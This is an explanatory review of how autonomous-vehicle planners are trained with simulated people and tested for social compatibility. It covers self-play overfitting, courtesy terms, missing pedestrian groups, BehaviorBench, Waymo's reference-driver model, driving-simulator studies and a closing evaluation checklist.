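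The researchers then had 60 people each play with one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best self-play agents in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adjusted to how the agents played. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction for a given task, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until the person gave in.

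In tests, a simulated pedestrian or driver who adapts to the planner can hide its errors. If an encounter ends without a crash, the developer should also check who changed course. A planner that always relies on others to adjust may score well even though it shares the road poorly.

The imitated player also behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so agents trained with it may have become better at handling unusual situations in general. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this explained the whole result, since agents trained with a varied population of other agents failed in much the same way as self-play agents. They did not rule it out, and suggested that training across many kitchens might force agents to learn more general habits.

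Later work partly supports that suggestion. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones, even if they had trained with varied partners. A method that varied both the partners and the kitchens still worked. For driving, this suggests that a planner should train with simulated people on many road layouts, so that it cannot rely on habits specific to one junction.

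### Pushing people who back off

In the yielding example, the 20-point loss discourages the planner from going first only if some simulated people refuse to yield. If everyone yields, going first earns 3 points every time.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that could choose the car's actions for the reactions they would produce in a human driver. To predict those reactions, they modelled the driver as always choosing the best response to the car, according to a reward function they had estimated from human driving.

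When the planner treated the human driver as a moving obstacle, the car merged behind them. With the new model, it merged in front, a plan that depended on the driver braking. It also blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and reversed slightly at a junction to encourage the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres, and a user study suggested that they influenced real drivers.

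Reversing to let someone go is courteous, but merging in front of a driver can be dangerous, because the model assumes that everyone notices and responds sensibly, and the driver may be looking at a phone. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, later described such plans as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". But even when the model is right and the driver brakes in time, they may resent having to.

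Anca Dragan, who worked on the 2016 study, helped to develop a remedy. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that planners of this kind had begun to cut people off and inch forward at junctions. They added a term for courtesy:

total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, C − C_alt)

C is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is what that cost would have been in some alternative scenario. The weight λ sets how courteous the car is. The car is penalized only for leaving the other driver worse off than in the alternative, and gets no reward for leaving them better off.

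In the yielding example, suppose the other driver loses 2 points by having to brake and λ is 1. Going first then earns 1 point instead of 3 when the other driver yields. With 95 per cent yielding, the average for going first falls from +1.85 to −0.05, so the planner waits. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when merging, and sometimes merge behind the other driver instead.

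The developer must choose the alternative against which courtesy is measured, as well as the weight given to courtesy. Sun and colleagues considered alternatives in which the car was absent, did everything possible to help, or kept doing what it had been doing. When a human driver wanted to turn right into the car's path, the courteous car slowed down under the first two alternatives. Under the third it went first, because keeping its speed left the driver no worse off than in that alternative.

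A courteous planner delays its passenger and anyone waiting behind the car. It also relies on the same model of the human driver, so if that model underestimates how much people dislike braking, the planner will still make them brake.

### People missing from the simulation

A planner can endanger one group of people even when the simulation's average yielding rate is accurate. Suppose 90 per cent of the people at a crossing are adults, who yield 97 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent are children, who yield half the time. The overall rate is 92.3 per cent, so going first earns an average of 1.23 points across everyone, but it loses an average of 8.5 with children. A planner that cannot distinguish children from adults will go first with both, even though the simulation contains the right number of children.

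Many simulations don't represent different groups of people. Every Aalto pedestrian has the same eye height and walking speed, and Wang and colleagues leave differences in age, mobility, attention and culture to future work. Rahmani and colleagues write that reinforcement learning research on mixed traffic has focused on controlling the ego vehicle rather than on producing varied people around it.

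Someone who walks at 1.2 metres per second crosses a 7-metre road in 5.8 seconds. In that time, a person with a walking frame moving at 0.8 metres per second would still have 2.3 metres to go. A planner trained only with the faster pedestrian might start moving too soon. A blind pedestrian cannot see the car slow down, so a planner that has learned to brake early to signal that people can cross might mistake the pedestrian's lack of response for yielding to the car.

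Simulating a child requires changing more than an adult model's height. For a car 30 metres away, lowering the eyes from 1.6 to 1.1 metres in the Leeds formula for eyesight raises the typical error in judging distance from about 4.8 to 6.4 metres. Children also differ from adults in attention and judgement, which the formula does not cover.

Differences in local customs cause a similar problem. The 95 and 80 per cent yielding rates in the example could come from two cities, and a planner trained for the first would drive too aggressively in the second. People also communicate in ways that many simulators omit. One participant in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) felt the lack of the headlight flash used to say thank you, the brief honk after merging and the short warning on a blind bend. A planner that receives only positions and speeds cannot learn to use or interpret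 these signals.

Developers can look for such errors by reporting collisions, waiting times and abrupt stops separately for each group and city. They can correct the errors by adding the missing people to the simulation, but this requires data on those people. Children and disabled people are a minority in ordinary recordings, and a model based on a handful of them may be little better than a guess.

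### People who learn

Real people also change their behaviour once they know how autonomous cars drive. In the yielding example, a fall in the yielding rate from 95 to 86 per cent is enough to make going first a bad choice, even if the simulation was perfect when training began.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly encountered a car designed to make them slow down. Online participants became more likely to pass the car instead of yielding, and those who drove in person learned to anticipate and avoid its manoeuvres. The online change was statistically significant on a highway and at an intersection but not at a roundabout. A short test of Sadigh and colleagues' planner could therefore overestimate how well its influence lasts.

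Drivers may respond differently to cautious cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an autonomous car. The experimenters concluded that the drivers were exploiting its defensive style. The review also cites Millard-Ball, who used game theory to predict such exploitation.

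The evidence for exploitation is disputed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites researchers who think drivers respond to how much they trust the technology rather than to how the car drives. Both reviews report that people follow autonomous cars more closely, but they disagree on whether people's speed becomes more or less steady. A smaller gap could mean that drivers are taking advantage of the car, or that they trust it not to brake without reason. A simulation would need different agents for each explanation, because a trusting driver might back off after one abrupt stop while an exploiting driver would not.

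### Robotaxis meeting robotaxis

A planner trained among simulated human drivers may be poorly prepared for vehicles that have no human driver. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports a filmed standoff between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab. The blog post does not explain the cause, and one video cannot show how common such encounters are.

The yielding example suggests two ways planners could go wrong when their cars meet, even if neither makes an error by the standards of its own training. If two companies train their planners among simulated people who yield 95 per cent of the time, both cars will go first and each will lose 20 points. If both companies use simulated people who yield 80 per cent of the time, both cars will wait.

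Two cars from one company may avoid a standoff because they share a convention, but that convention may not work with another company's car. Companies could exchange planners for use in simulation, but they would have to share valuable software. They could instead build models of competitors' cars from recordings, but they would have to repeat this after each update. A random delay before moving off would be a simple way to end many standoffs, as long as both cars could still stop if they started together.

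### Varied agents

Training with a varied population protects a planner from relying on one yielding rate, but variety alone may change little. Suppose half the simulated people yield 95 per cent of the time and half yield 80 per cent. If the planner cannot distinguish them, it faces an average yielding rate of 87.5 per cent. Going first then earns 0.125 points on average, so the planner still goes first and still loses an average of 1.6 points per encounter with the group that yields less often.

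A planner does better if the simulated people reveal their intentions as real people do, for example by slowing down early. The planner then needs more training to learn these cues, and the developer has to make them realistic. *OvercookedV2 (2025)* tested Carroll and colleagues' cooking-game agents and found that even those trained with a human model failed when a person did something as simple as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

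A varied population can also leave out people who prefer something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a person who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although onion soup takes fewer moves. An agent whose partners all maximised the score had encountered only partners who made onion soup, and it spoiled the tomato soup. Likewise, some pedestrians will not step out until a car has stopped completely, and a population of agents that all try to cross as fast as possible would not include them.

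### Uncertainty about yielding

A planner can also account for uncertainty about the yielding rate. If rates of 95 and 80 per cent are equally likely, a cautious rule would be to wait whenever going first loses points at even one of them. That avoids the loss of 1.6 points at 80 per cent, but it gives up a gain of 1.85 points wherever people do yield 95 per cent of the time. The wider the range of rates a developer allows for, the more the car waits, and a wide enough range leads to the freezing robot problem.

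The planner does better by finding out which rate applies than by guessing. If it knew, it would go in one case and wait in the other, and would average 0.925 points, compared with 0.125 if it always went. In related work, Sadigh and colleagues gave a car extra reward for actions that reduced its uncertainty about the other driver. For instance, the car might edge towards a lane to see whether the driver makes room.

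Each probe takes time and puts some pressure on the other person, who may brake only because the car moved. The method can also choose only among the kinds of driver the developer has thought of. Carroll and colleagues found that a confident but wrong model can be worse than none. A planner that relied on an imitation of one player got stuck in loops when it met a slightly different player.

### Hard safety limits

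A developer can forbid certain actions regardless of the reward. Rahmani and colleagues mention a method that enforces safety constraints during training. Errors in the simulated people also affect these constraints. For example, if simulated drivers always brake, a planner can cut in front of them without ever violating a limit on collisions.

A limit based on stopping distance avoids that problem, but it slows the car. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling at about 22 km/h or less. If the rule applied whenever someone stood near the kerb, the car would have to drive that slowly along any busy shopping street.

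Limits can also make a planner pushier. Suppose the car can always stop in time, so the loss when someone refuses to yield falls from 20 points to 4. Going first is then better than waiting if people yield more than 57 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent yield, the planner should have waited when the loss was 20 points, but now it gains an average of 1.6 points by going. The car hits nobody, but one person in five sees it move towards them and stop abruptly. Preventing this requires a courtesy term or a rule about who has priority.

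### Refitting on new data

Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people with the current version of an agent, refitting the human model and training again. For a planner, this is the most direct way to correct a wrong yielding rate and to follow people as they adapt. It is also slow, because measuring a true rate near 87 per cent to within 2 percentage points takes about 1,100 encounters, and each kind of junction in each city needs its own measurement. Some of those encounters will involve a planner that still has the error.

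The recordings depend on how the planner drove. If it went first only when the other person had already slowed down, nearly everyone in the data will have yielded, and the refitted model will overestimate how often people do. If it always waited, the data will contain no new evidence about whether people would have yielded had it gone first, and a planner trained on the refitted model may go on waiting. A developer can collect that evidence by having the car occasionally go first where it could still stop safely, but this exposes members of the public to the planner's errors.

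## Testing the planner on unfamiliar traffic and real people

Before a planner drives on public roads, developers need to find as many of its errors as possible. They can use four kinds of test, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | What it requires | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar simulated traffic | hours or days of computing | the planner does not depend on its training partners' habits |
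| A model of a careful driver | a collection of dangerous situations to simulate | the planner avoids crashes about as well as an attentive person |
| People in a driving simulator or virtual reality | volunteers, equipment and weeks of work | people understand the planner's driving and feel safe, in the situations tested |
| Public roads | a fleet of cars and months of driving | this version of the software causes few problems in this area |

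### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026, tests a planner in eight kinds of traffic: IDM drivers, SMART drivers, replayed recordings, self-play drivers with a simple reward, self-play drivers in aggressive, normal and cautious styles, and a mixture of those three styles. It has two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, one chosen at random and the other made up of the most interactive scenes, such as those where many paths cross or the ego vehicle must change lanes in a crowd.

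A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its destination. Otherwise its score depends on lane alignment (50 per cent), keeping to the centre of the lane (30 per cent) and comfort (20 per cent). The score does not include how hard other drivers had to brake.

The test takes little computing time. With a simple planner in IDM traffic, a scene takes 1.84 seconds on one processor core, compared with 27 seconds in nuPlan. At that speed, running both sets in all eight kinds of traffic would take about eight hours.

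The table below compares four planners on the interactive scenes. PDM is a rule-based planner that simulates 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the best. The self-play planner trained only with copies of itself, using the same simple reward as the self-play traffic.

| Planner | Score in self-play traffic | Score in IDM traffic | Change | At-fault collisions, self-play traffic | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic |
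|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59 | 45 | −24% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| PDM | 29 | 24 | −18% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| IDM | 21 | 15 | −27% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 34 | 28 | −17% | 3.5% | 14.3% |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play planner has overfitted, meaning it adapted too closely to its training partners. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because all four planners did worse among IDM drivers. The IDM planner lost the largest share of its score, even though it was never trained and so could not have overfitted.

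IDM traffic may be harder to drive in than self-play traffic. BehaviorBench removes cars when they reach their destinations, so self-play drivers, who tend to hurry, may leave the roads emptier. In the training run with a published breakdown, the self-play planner reached its destination in 97 per cent of scenes among self-play drivers and 80 per cent among IDM drivers. The collisions it caused account for only 3.5 points of that 17-point drop. In most of the other failures, it presumably ran out of time or another car hit it.

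The collision rates support the conclusion better. The self-play planner caused 5 collisions in 1,000 scenes among copies of itself and 40 among IDM drivers, while PDM's count rose only from 9 to 17. But PDM cannot change lanes, so it seldom needs an IDM driver to make room. The SMART planner can change lanes, and it caused four times as many collisions among IDM drivers as among self-play drivers, although it had trained with neither. Some of the self-play planner's extra collisions probably happen because IDM drivers don't respond to cars moving in from the side.

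On the random scenes, the self-play planner's collision rate rose from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent and PDM's from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. The two increases are similar, and each rate is based on only 2 to 14 collisions.

The best evidence of overfitting comes from tests during training. The self-play planner almost never caused collisions with copies of itself. It caused them about ten times as often among IDM drivers, and that rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps. A version with a more detailed reward had an even larger gap, and more practice with copies evidently did not teach either version to handle IDM drivers.

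Overfitting is therefore likely, but its extent is unclear. A better test would be to train a second version of the planner in IDM traffic and run both versions in both kinds of traffic, as Fu and colleagues did with replayed and IDM drivers. It would indicate overfitting if each version did best in the traffic it was trained in, whereas worse results for both among IDM drivers would mean that IDM traffic is harder.

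Cautious traffic was difficult too. Four of the five planners in the full comparison had their lowest interactive score among cautious drivers, who move slowly and wait at junctions. PDM reached its destination in only 9 per cent of these scenes, and the SMART planner caused a collision in 36 per cent. Testing only with aggressive drivers would miss these failures.

The fifth planner, a hybrid, follows PDM. If all of PDM's proposals fail, it simulates each of the self-play planner's eight most probable actions for one second and picks the best. It had the highest score in nearly every kind of traffic, which suggests that a developer can reduce the weaknesses of self-play without retraining. Its score still fell by 23 per cent between self-play and IDM traffic.

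BehaviorBench has no traffic lights. Its pedestrians also do not react, so a planner could pass in all eight kinds of traffic and still be unable to share a crossing with people.

### When the traffic changes the ranking

Replacing the traffic can also change which planner looks best. In November 2025, Peng and colleagues tested planners in nuPlan with IDM drivers and then in nuPlan-R, their version with learned drivers. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 planners in nuPlan with SMART drivers instead. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same SMART traffic to test a new planner against earlier ones.

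The table shows scores on nuPlan's hard scenes. PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner called PDM above. Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF learned by imitation. The IDM column uses Peng and colleagues' figures, which are within 1.3 points of those in *Driving is a Game*.

| Planner | IDM drivers | nuPlan-R's learned drivers | SMART drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 | 63.1 |
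| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 | 57.5 |

PDM-Closed leads Diffusion-Planner by 6 points among IDM drivers but trails it by 8 in nuPlan-R, where the simulated drivers are learned. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that simple traffic makes rule-based planners look better than they are and hides the strengths of learned ones. But PDM-Closed leads by 11 points among SMART drivers, which are also learned, so the two kinds of learned traffic support opposite conclusions.

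The hard set puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against every other planner, because it contains the 20 scenes on which PDM-Closed scored lowest out of 100 for each of 14 scene types. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion-Planner even in nuPlan-R, scoring 90.6 to 88.5.

One way to check the simulated traffic is to have the ego vehicle follow the human driver's recorded path. On the random scenes, this recorded driving scored 76 among IDM drivers and 94 among nuPlan-R's learned drivers. PDM-Closed, a planner that cannot change lanes, scored 92 among IDM drivers, well above the human driving. This is partly because a recorded path cannot adapt when IDM drivers leave their own recorded courses and get in its way.

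A high score for human driving, such as the 94 here, is only weak evidence that the traffic is realistic, though a low score would be a reason to distrust it. Because nuPlan-R leaves the less interactive drivers on log replay, the recorded human path naturally fits with them. The path would fit at least as well with full log replay, even though nobody in it reacts.

Diffusion-Planner may also have an advantage in nuPlan-R because it uses the same kind of neural network as the simulated drivers. That cannot be the whole explanation, since PlanTF uses a different kind and gained 13 points. Another possibility is that imitation planners, which learn from recorded traffic, adapt poorly to IDM drivers, as Jaeger and colleagues found.

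A different weakness of the SMART traffic is that it leaves out less common movements, which are the ones a planner is least likely to anticipate. This happens because Hagedorn and colleagues always use the model's most probable movement to make tests repeatable.

Peng and colleagues found that their traffic matched recordings much more closely than IDM traffic did in the variety of paths and the spread of times to collision, so it is a better choice when those features matter. But nobody has checked whether either kind of learned driver reacts as a person would when a planner does something unusual, so neither can be trusted to settle a ranking alone. A developer can have more confidence in a result that holds in all three kinds of traffic. If the results disagree, the next step is to watch individual scenes and judge whose behaviour was implausible.

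More interactive traffic helps detect certain skills. *Driving is a Game* compares two planners that choose from the same set of possible paths. SPDM assumes that other cars will keep their current speed and direction. BIBeR calculates how each driver would respond to the others, and relies less on these calculations when a driver's movements do not match them. On 30 lane-change scenes, SPDM led 84 to 81 among IDM drivers, but BIBeR led 70 to 63 among SMART drivers. Thirty scenes are too few to be conclusive, but the reversal makes sense because a planner gains little from predicting reactions if the drivers around it hardly react.

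Hagedorn and colleagues found that nearly all overall scores dropped in SMART traffic, although many planners did better at lane changes and turns. Planners trained in closed loop were the most stable. In the hardest scenes, the learned planners' performance collapsed abruptly, while the rule-based planners still handled basic driving reasonably well. A developer who looked only at an average over ordinary scenes would miss this collapse.

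### A model of a careful driver

Traffic tests compare planners with one another. A planner could outperform all the others and still respond to danger worse than a person, so the next test should compare planners against a human standard.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) presents a model of how human drivers avoid collisions, developed by Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Waymo calls the model the Reference Driver, or ReD, and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. The basic method is to simulate the same dangerous situation twice, once with the planner driving and once with the model driving, and compare the outcomes.

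The model applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, people act so that what they observe stays close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects to keep moving, stay in lane and not crash. When another car threatens those expectations, the driver looks for a plan that would restore them. In the model this happens in five steps:

1. **Seeing.** The driver judges distance and speed from the size of the other car's image on the eye and how fast it grows, which psychologists call looming. The driver cannot detect looming below a certain rate.
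2. **Predicting.** The model generates many possible paths for the other car. It favours those that follow traffic rules until the other car starts to break them.
3. **Accumulating surprise.** Evidence that the present plan will end badly builds up over time. The driver makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.
4. **Choosing.** The driver considers a limited number of plans and weighs collisions, safety margins, speed, lane position and the effort of braking or steering hard.
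5. **Acting.** Moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds.

Looming explains why people are slow to notice that a distant car is braking. For a car straight ahead, it is approximately:

looming = width of the car × closing speed / distance²

If a car 1.8 metres wide is 22.5 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 1 metre per second, its image grows by about 0.0036 radians per second. At 45 metres, the image grows a quarter as fast for the same closing speed. A driver twice as far away must therefore be closing four times as fast to notice that the gap is shrinking.

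In one simulation, both cars travelled at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver behind took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to move its foot. Its car covered 21 metres before it began to slow.

### How well the model matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted its settings by hand for the first two and left them unchanged for the third.

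| Conflict | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | earlier studies of response times, and recorded driving in the US and Africa | close match for how response time and braking depend on urgency |
| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | 21 or 22 drivers for each of three angles, in a UK simulator | same main outcomes, but steering too late in one version |
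| A car turns into the driver's path without yielding | 26 drivers in each of two versions, in a Canadian simulator | median response times generally within 0.2 seconds |

The third result is the most convincing because the researchers had not fitted the model to those drivers. They also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model responded too quickly and avoided every crash in the more urgent turning conflict, where many people had crashed. Comparing a planner with that version would hold it to a standard that people do not meet.

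The model crashes in some of the same situations as people. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most participants failed to avoid it, and so did the model in 82 per cent of simulations. Having the model evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its failure rate to 52 per cent. A planner can therefore match the reference driver in such a conflict and still be likely to crash.

### Careful and typical drivers

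The reference driver always watches the road, unlike typical drivers. Even in the urgent turning conflict, about one participant in ten crashed without noticeably reacting. Schumann and colleagues suggest that distraction, which their model leaves out, may explain this.

Whether a planner passes can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose attentive drivers avoid a crash in 80 per cent of a set of conflicts, but one driver in ten never reacts and always crashes. Drivers as a whole then avoid 72 per cent. A planner that avoids 75 per cent would pass against the average driver but fail against an attentive one.

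Waymo describes its standard as a "careful, competent" driver. In the published tests this mostly means an attentive driver, since the human data came from volunteers and ordinary drivers rather than from people chosen for their caution. Anticipating risks before a conflict begins is a large part of careful driving. Waymo says the model can do this too, but all three comparisons with people start after someone else has created the danger.

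The reference driver would probably be a poor training partner, because it is never distracted and its responses vary less than people's. Every simulation uses the same settings.

Passing this test shows that a planner can avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause, but not whether the planner itself creates hazards for others. To test this, a developer could put the reference driver in the car behind and measure how hard it has to brake when the ego vehicle cuts in. Because the reference driver reacts with a human delay, it may have to brake much harder than a simulated driver that reacts instantly.

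The published version of the model has been compared with people only in situations with one other vehicle, which never reacted. It cannot yet serve as a standard for negotiating a merge, and it does not model pedestrians. Waymo also helped create the standard by which it judges its own cars, though Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can examine the model independently.

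### People in a driving simulator

None of the tests so far can measure whether people understand a planner's intentions or feel safe near it. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) points out that developers usually test planners for interactive traffic without any people. Tests with people are often small. The original study of Sadigh and colleagues' planner, for example, had eight participants, who saw the road from above.

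Scarì and colleagues propose a framework that divides the evaluation into four parts. They tried it with a modified version of that planner. Twenty people took part in pairs, wearing virtual reality headsets and using steering wheels and pedals. In each encounter, one car drove on a highway while the other joined from a slip road. Each person drove 40 test encounters, half with the other participant and half with the automated car. The researchers told participants that every encounter would be with the other person, so that opinions about automation would not affect the results.

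| Part of the framework | What the researchers measured | Automated car compared with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to interact | collisions and who merged first | 11 collisions against 3 |
| Effort for the person | time spent looking at the other car | longer in both lanes |
| Effect on the person | feeling of safety, reported with buttons on the wheel | people felt safe less often |
| The person's perception | questionnaire after the drives | many found the automated cars aggressive or hard to predict |

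The difference in collisions was not statistically significant, while the difference in looking time was. Scarì and colleagues conclude that the planner would have seemed about as good as a human driver on ordinary performance measures, but that the human measures revealed problems.

The conclusion about human measures is reasonable, but the experiment was too small to show that the automated car was as safe as a person. The collision rate was about 3 per cent with the automated car and 1 per cent with a person. The 14 collisions split 11 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 6 per cent of the time if both kinds of partner were equally risky. Reliably detecting a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would take roughly 770 encounters with each kind of partner. People may have felt less safe because they were in more danger.

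The researchers left the collisions out of their other analyses, so the longer looking times do not come from the crashes themselves, but a crash could have affected later encounters. The automated cars were always green or grey and the human drivers' cars were blue or yellow, so participants could learn which colours to avoid. One participant said they tended to overtake when a car's colour made them expect dangerous behaviour. Giving the cars random colours would prevent this, although participants would find it harder to describe particular partners afterwards.

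How long drivers look at a car is also an indirect measure of effort. The researchers interpret longer looks as a sign that the automated car was harder to understand, and the questionnaire answers support this interpretation. One participant described "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour". However, the simulated cars had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to see each other. Most participants were also young students and researchers from the university where the study took place.

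Of the 13 people who noticed a difference between the colours, seven became more cautious and five tried to get ahead. An average over all 13 could show little change, even though almost all of them behaved differently. Developers should therefore report the spread of reactions and check whether the planner copes with both reactions.

### Pedestrians in virtual reality

A headset can also put a person at the kerb of a simulated street. Scarì and colleagues note that studies of pedestrians and automated vehicles are common, but most use cars that follow a fixed, prerecorded course. Such a study can show whether people understand early braking or a sign on the car, but it can't test a planner because the car does not respond when the person steps out or hesitates. Scarì and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Camara, Dickinson and Fox as one of the few exceptions, in which the car used game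 theory to respond to the pedestrian.

Testing a planner this way requires the simulator to send it the person's tracked position and let it drive in real time. The developer can then record who went first, how close the car came to the person, whether the person stepped back and how safe they felt. Asking the person midway through the encounter to predict the car's next move would directly test how predictable the car is, although the interruption might change what happens afterward.

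Virtual cars cannot injure people, so participants may take risks that they would avoid on a street. In the game-of-chicken experiments, for example, a collision was equivalent to a delay of only 100 seconds. Virtual reality is therefore more useful for comparing two planners under the same conditions than for estimating how often people will step out on a real road.

In another method, called Wizard of Oz, a hidden person drives a car that appears to have no driver. This brings back real streets and real danger, but because the planner isn't driving, it tests only how people respond to a car that seems to drive itself.

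### Evidence from the road

Crashes are too rare to measure a planner's safety quickly, so road tests also need to count conflicts, in which two road users nearly collide. A common measure is the time between one road user leaving a point and the other reaching it. The Leeds tuning experiment used this measure with a limit of 1.5 seconds.

Suppose human drivers have 20 close encounters in every 10,000 crossings on certain streets, and an autonomous car has 10 in 10,000 crossings. With a count that small, the car's true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. That whole range is below 20, so the car probably does better. The comparison is fair only if the streets, times of day and numbers of pedestrians are similar.

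A low conflict count should come with a record of who gave way. If pedestrians give way in 80 per cent of encounters with the autonomous car and 50 per cent with human drivers, the car may have few conflicts only because pedestrians do most of the avoiding.

Hard braking needs similar care, because a total for the car's own braking mixes good and bad decisions, as the reports from Waymo and Zoox test drivers showed. An autonomous car's sensors can also record braking by the vehicles behind it, which matters more for judging courtesy. To separate planning errors from perception errors, a developer can correct the list of objects in a recorded scene and run the planner again. If it still brakes hard without reason, the error is in the planner.

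Complaints can reveal fear and annoyance that sensors miss. The pedestrian startled when a Waymo started moving behind him would not appear in a count of collisions, and perhaps not in a count of conflicts. But the number of complaints also depends on how many people encountered the cars, whether they knew where to complain and how unusual the cars still seemed. Complaints per 10,000 trips, compared before and after a software update, would be more informative than a total, though a fall in that rate could mean either that the cars drove better or that people had given up reporting.

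Public videos add detail about how an encounter unfolded. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen used such videos to study how other drivers reacted to a self-driving car, according to Scarì and colleagues. Researchers can find problems this way that nobody thought to measure, but they can't tell how common those problems are, because people are more likely to film and share strange encounters than smooth ones.

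### A checklist for claims of social compatibility

A developer who describes a planner as socially compatible should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Which standard does the claim use?** Law, custom, expectation and welfare can require different actions.
2. **Did the planner train with the simulated people used in the test?** If so, a good score may reflect familiarity with their habits.
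3. **How did other planners do in the same traffic?** If all of them scored lower, the traffic may be harder and the fall is weak evidence of overfitting.
4. **How does recorded human driving score?** If it does badly, the test may be penalising normal behaviour.
5. **Did the pedestrians react to the car?** Replayed pedestrians cannot show whether a planner shares a crossing well.
6. **Who gave way?** A planner can avoid collisions by making everyone else brake, wait or step back.
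7. **Is the human standard a careful driver or a typical one?** A planner can beat the average driver, including distracted ones, and still fall short of an attentive one.
8. **Did real people meet this planner, and did they know what they were facing?** Their expectations of automated cars can change how they behave and what they report.
9. **How many events support the result?** "No significant difference" means little when it rests on a dozen collisions.
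10. **Do the results cover different groups, places and software versions separately?** A good average can hide poor treatment of children, and an update can make earlier road data out of date.
11. **Can outsiders repeat the test?** Independent researchers need the scenes, the simulated people and the scoring rules, or access to the road data.
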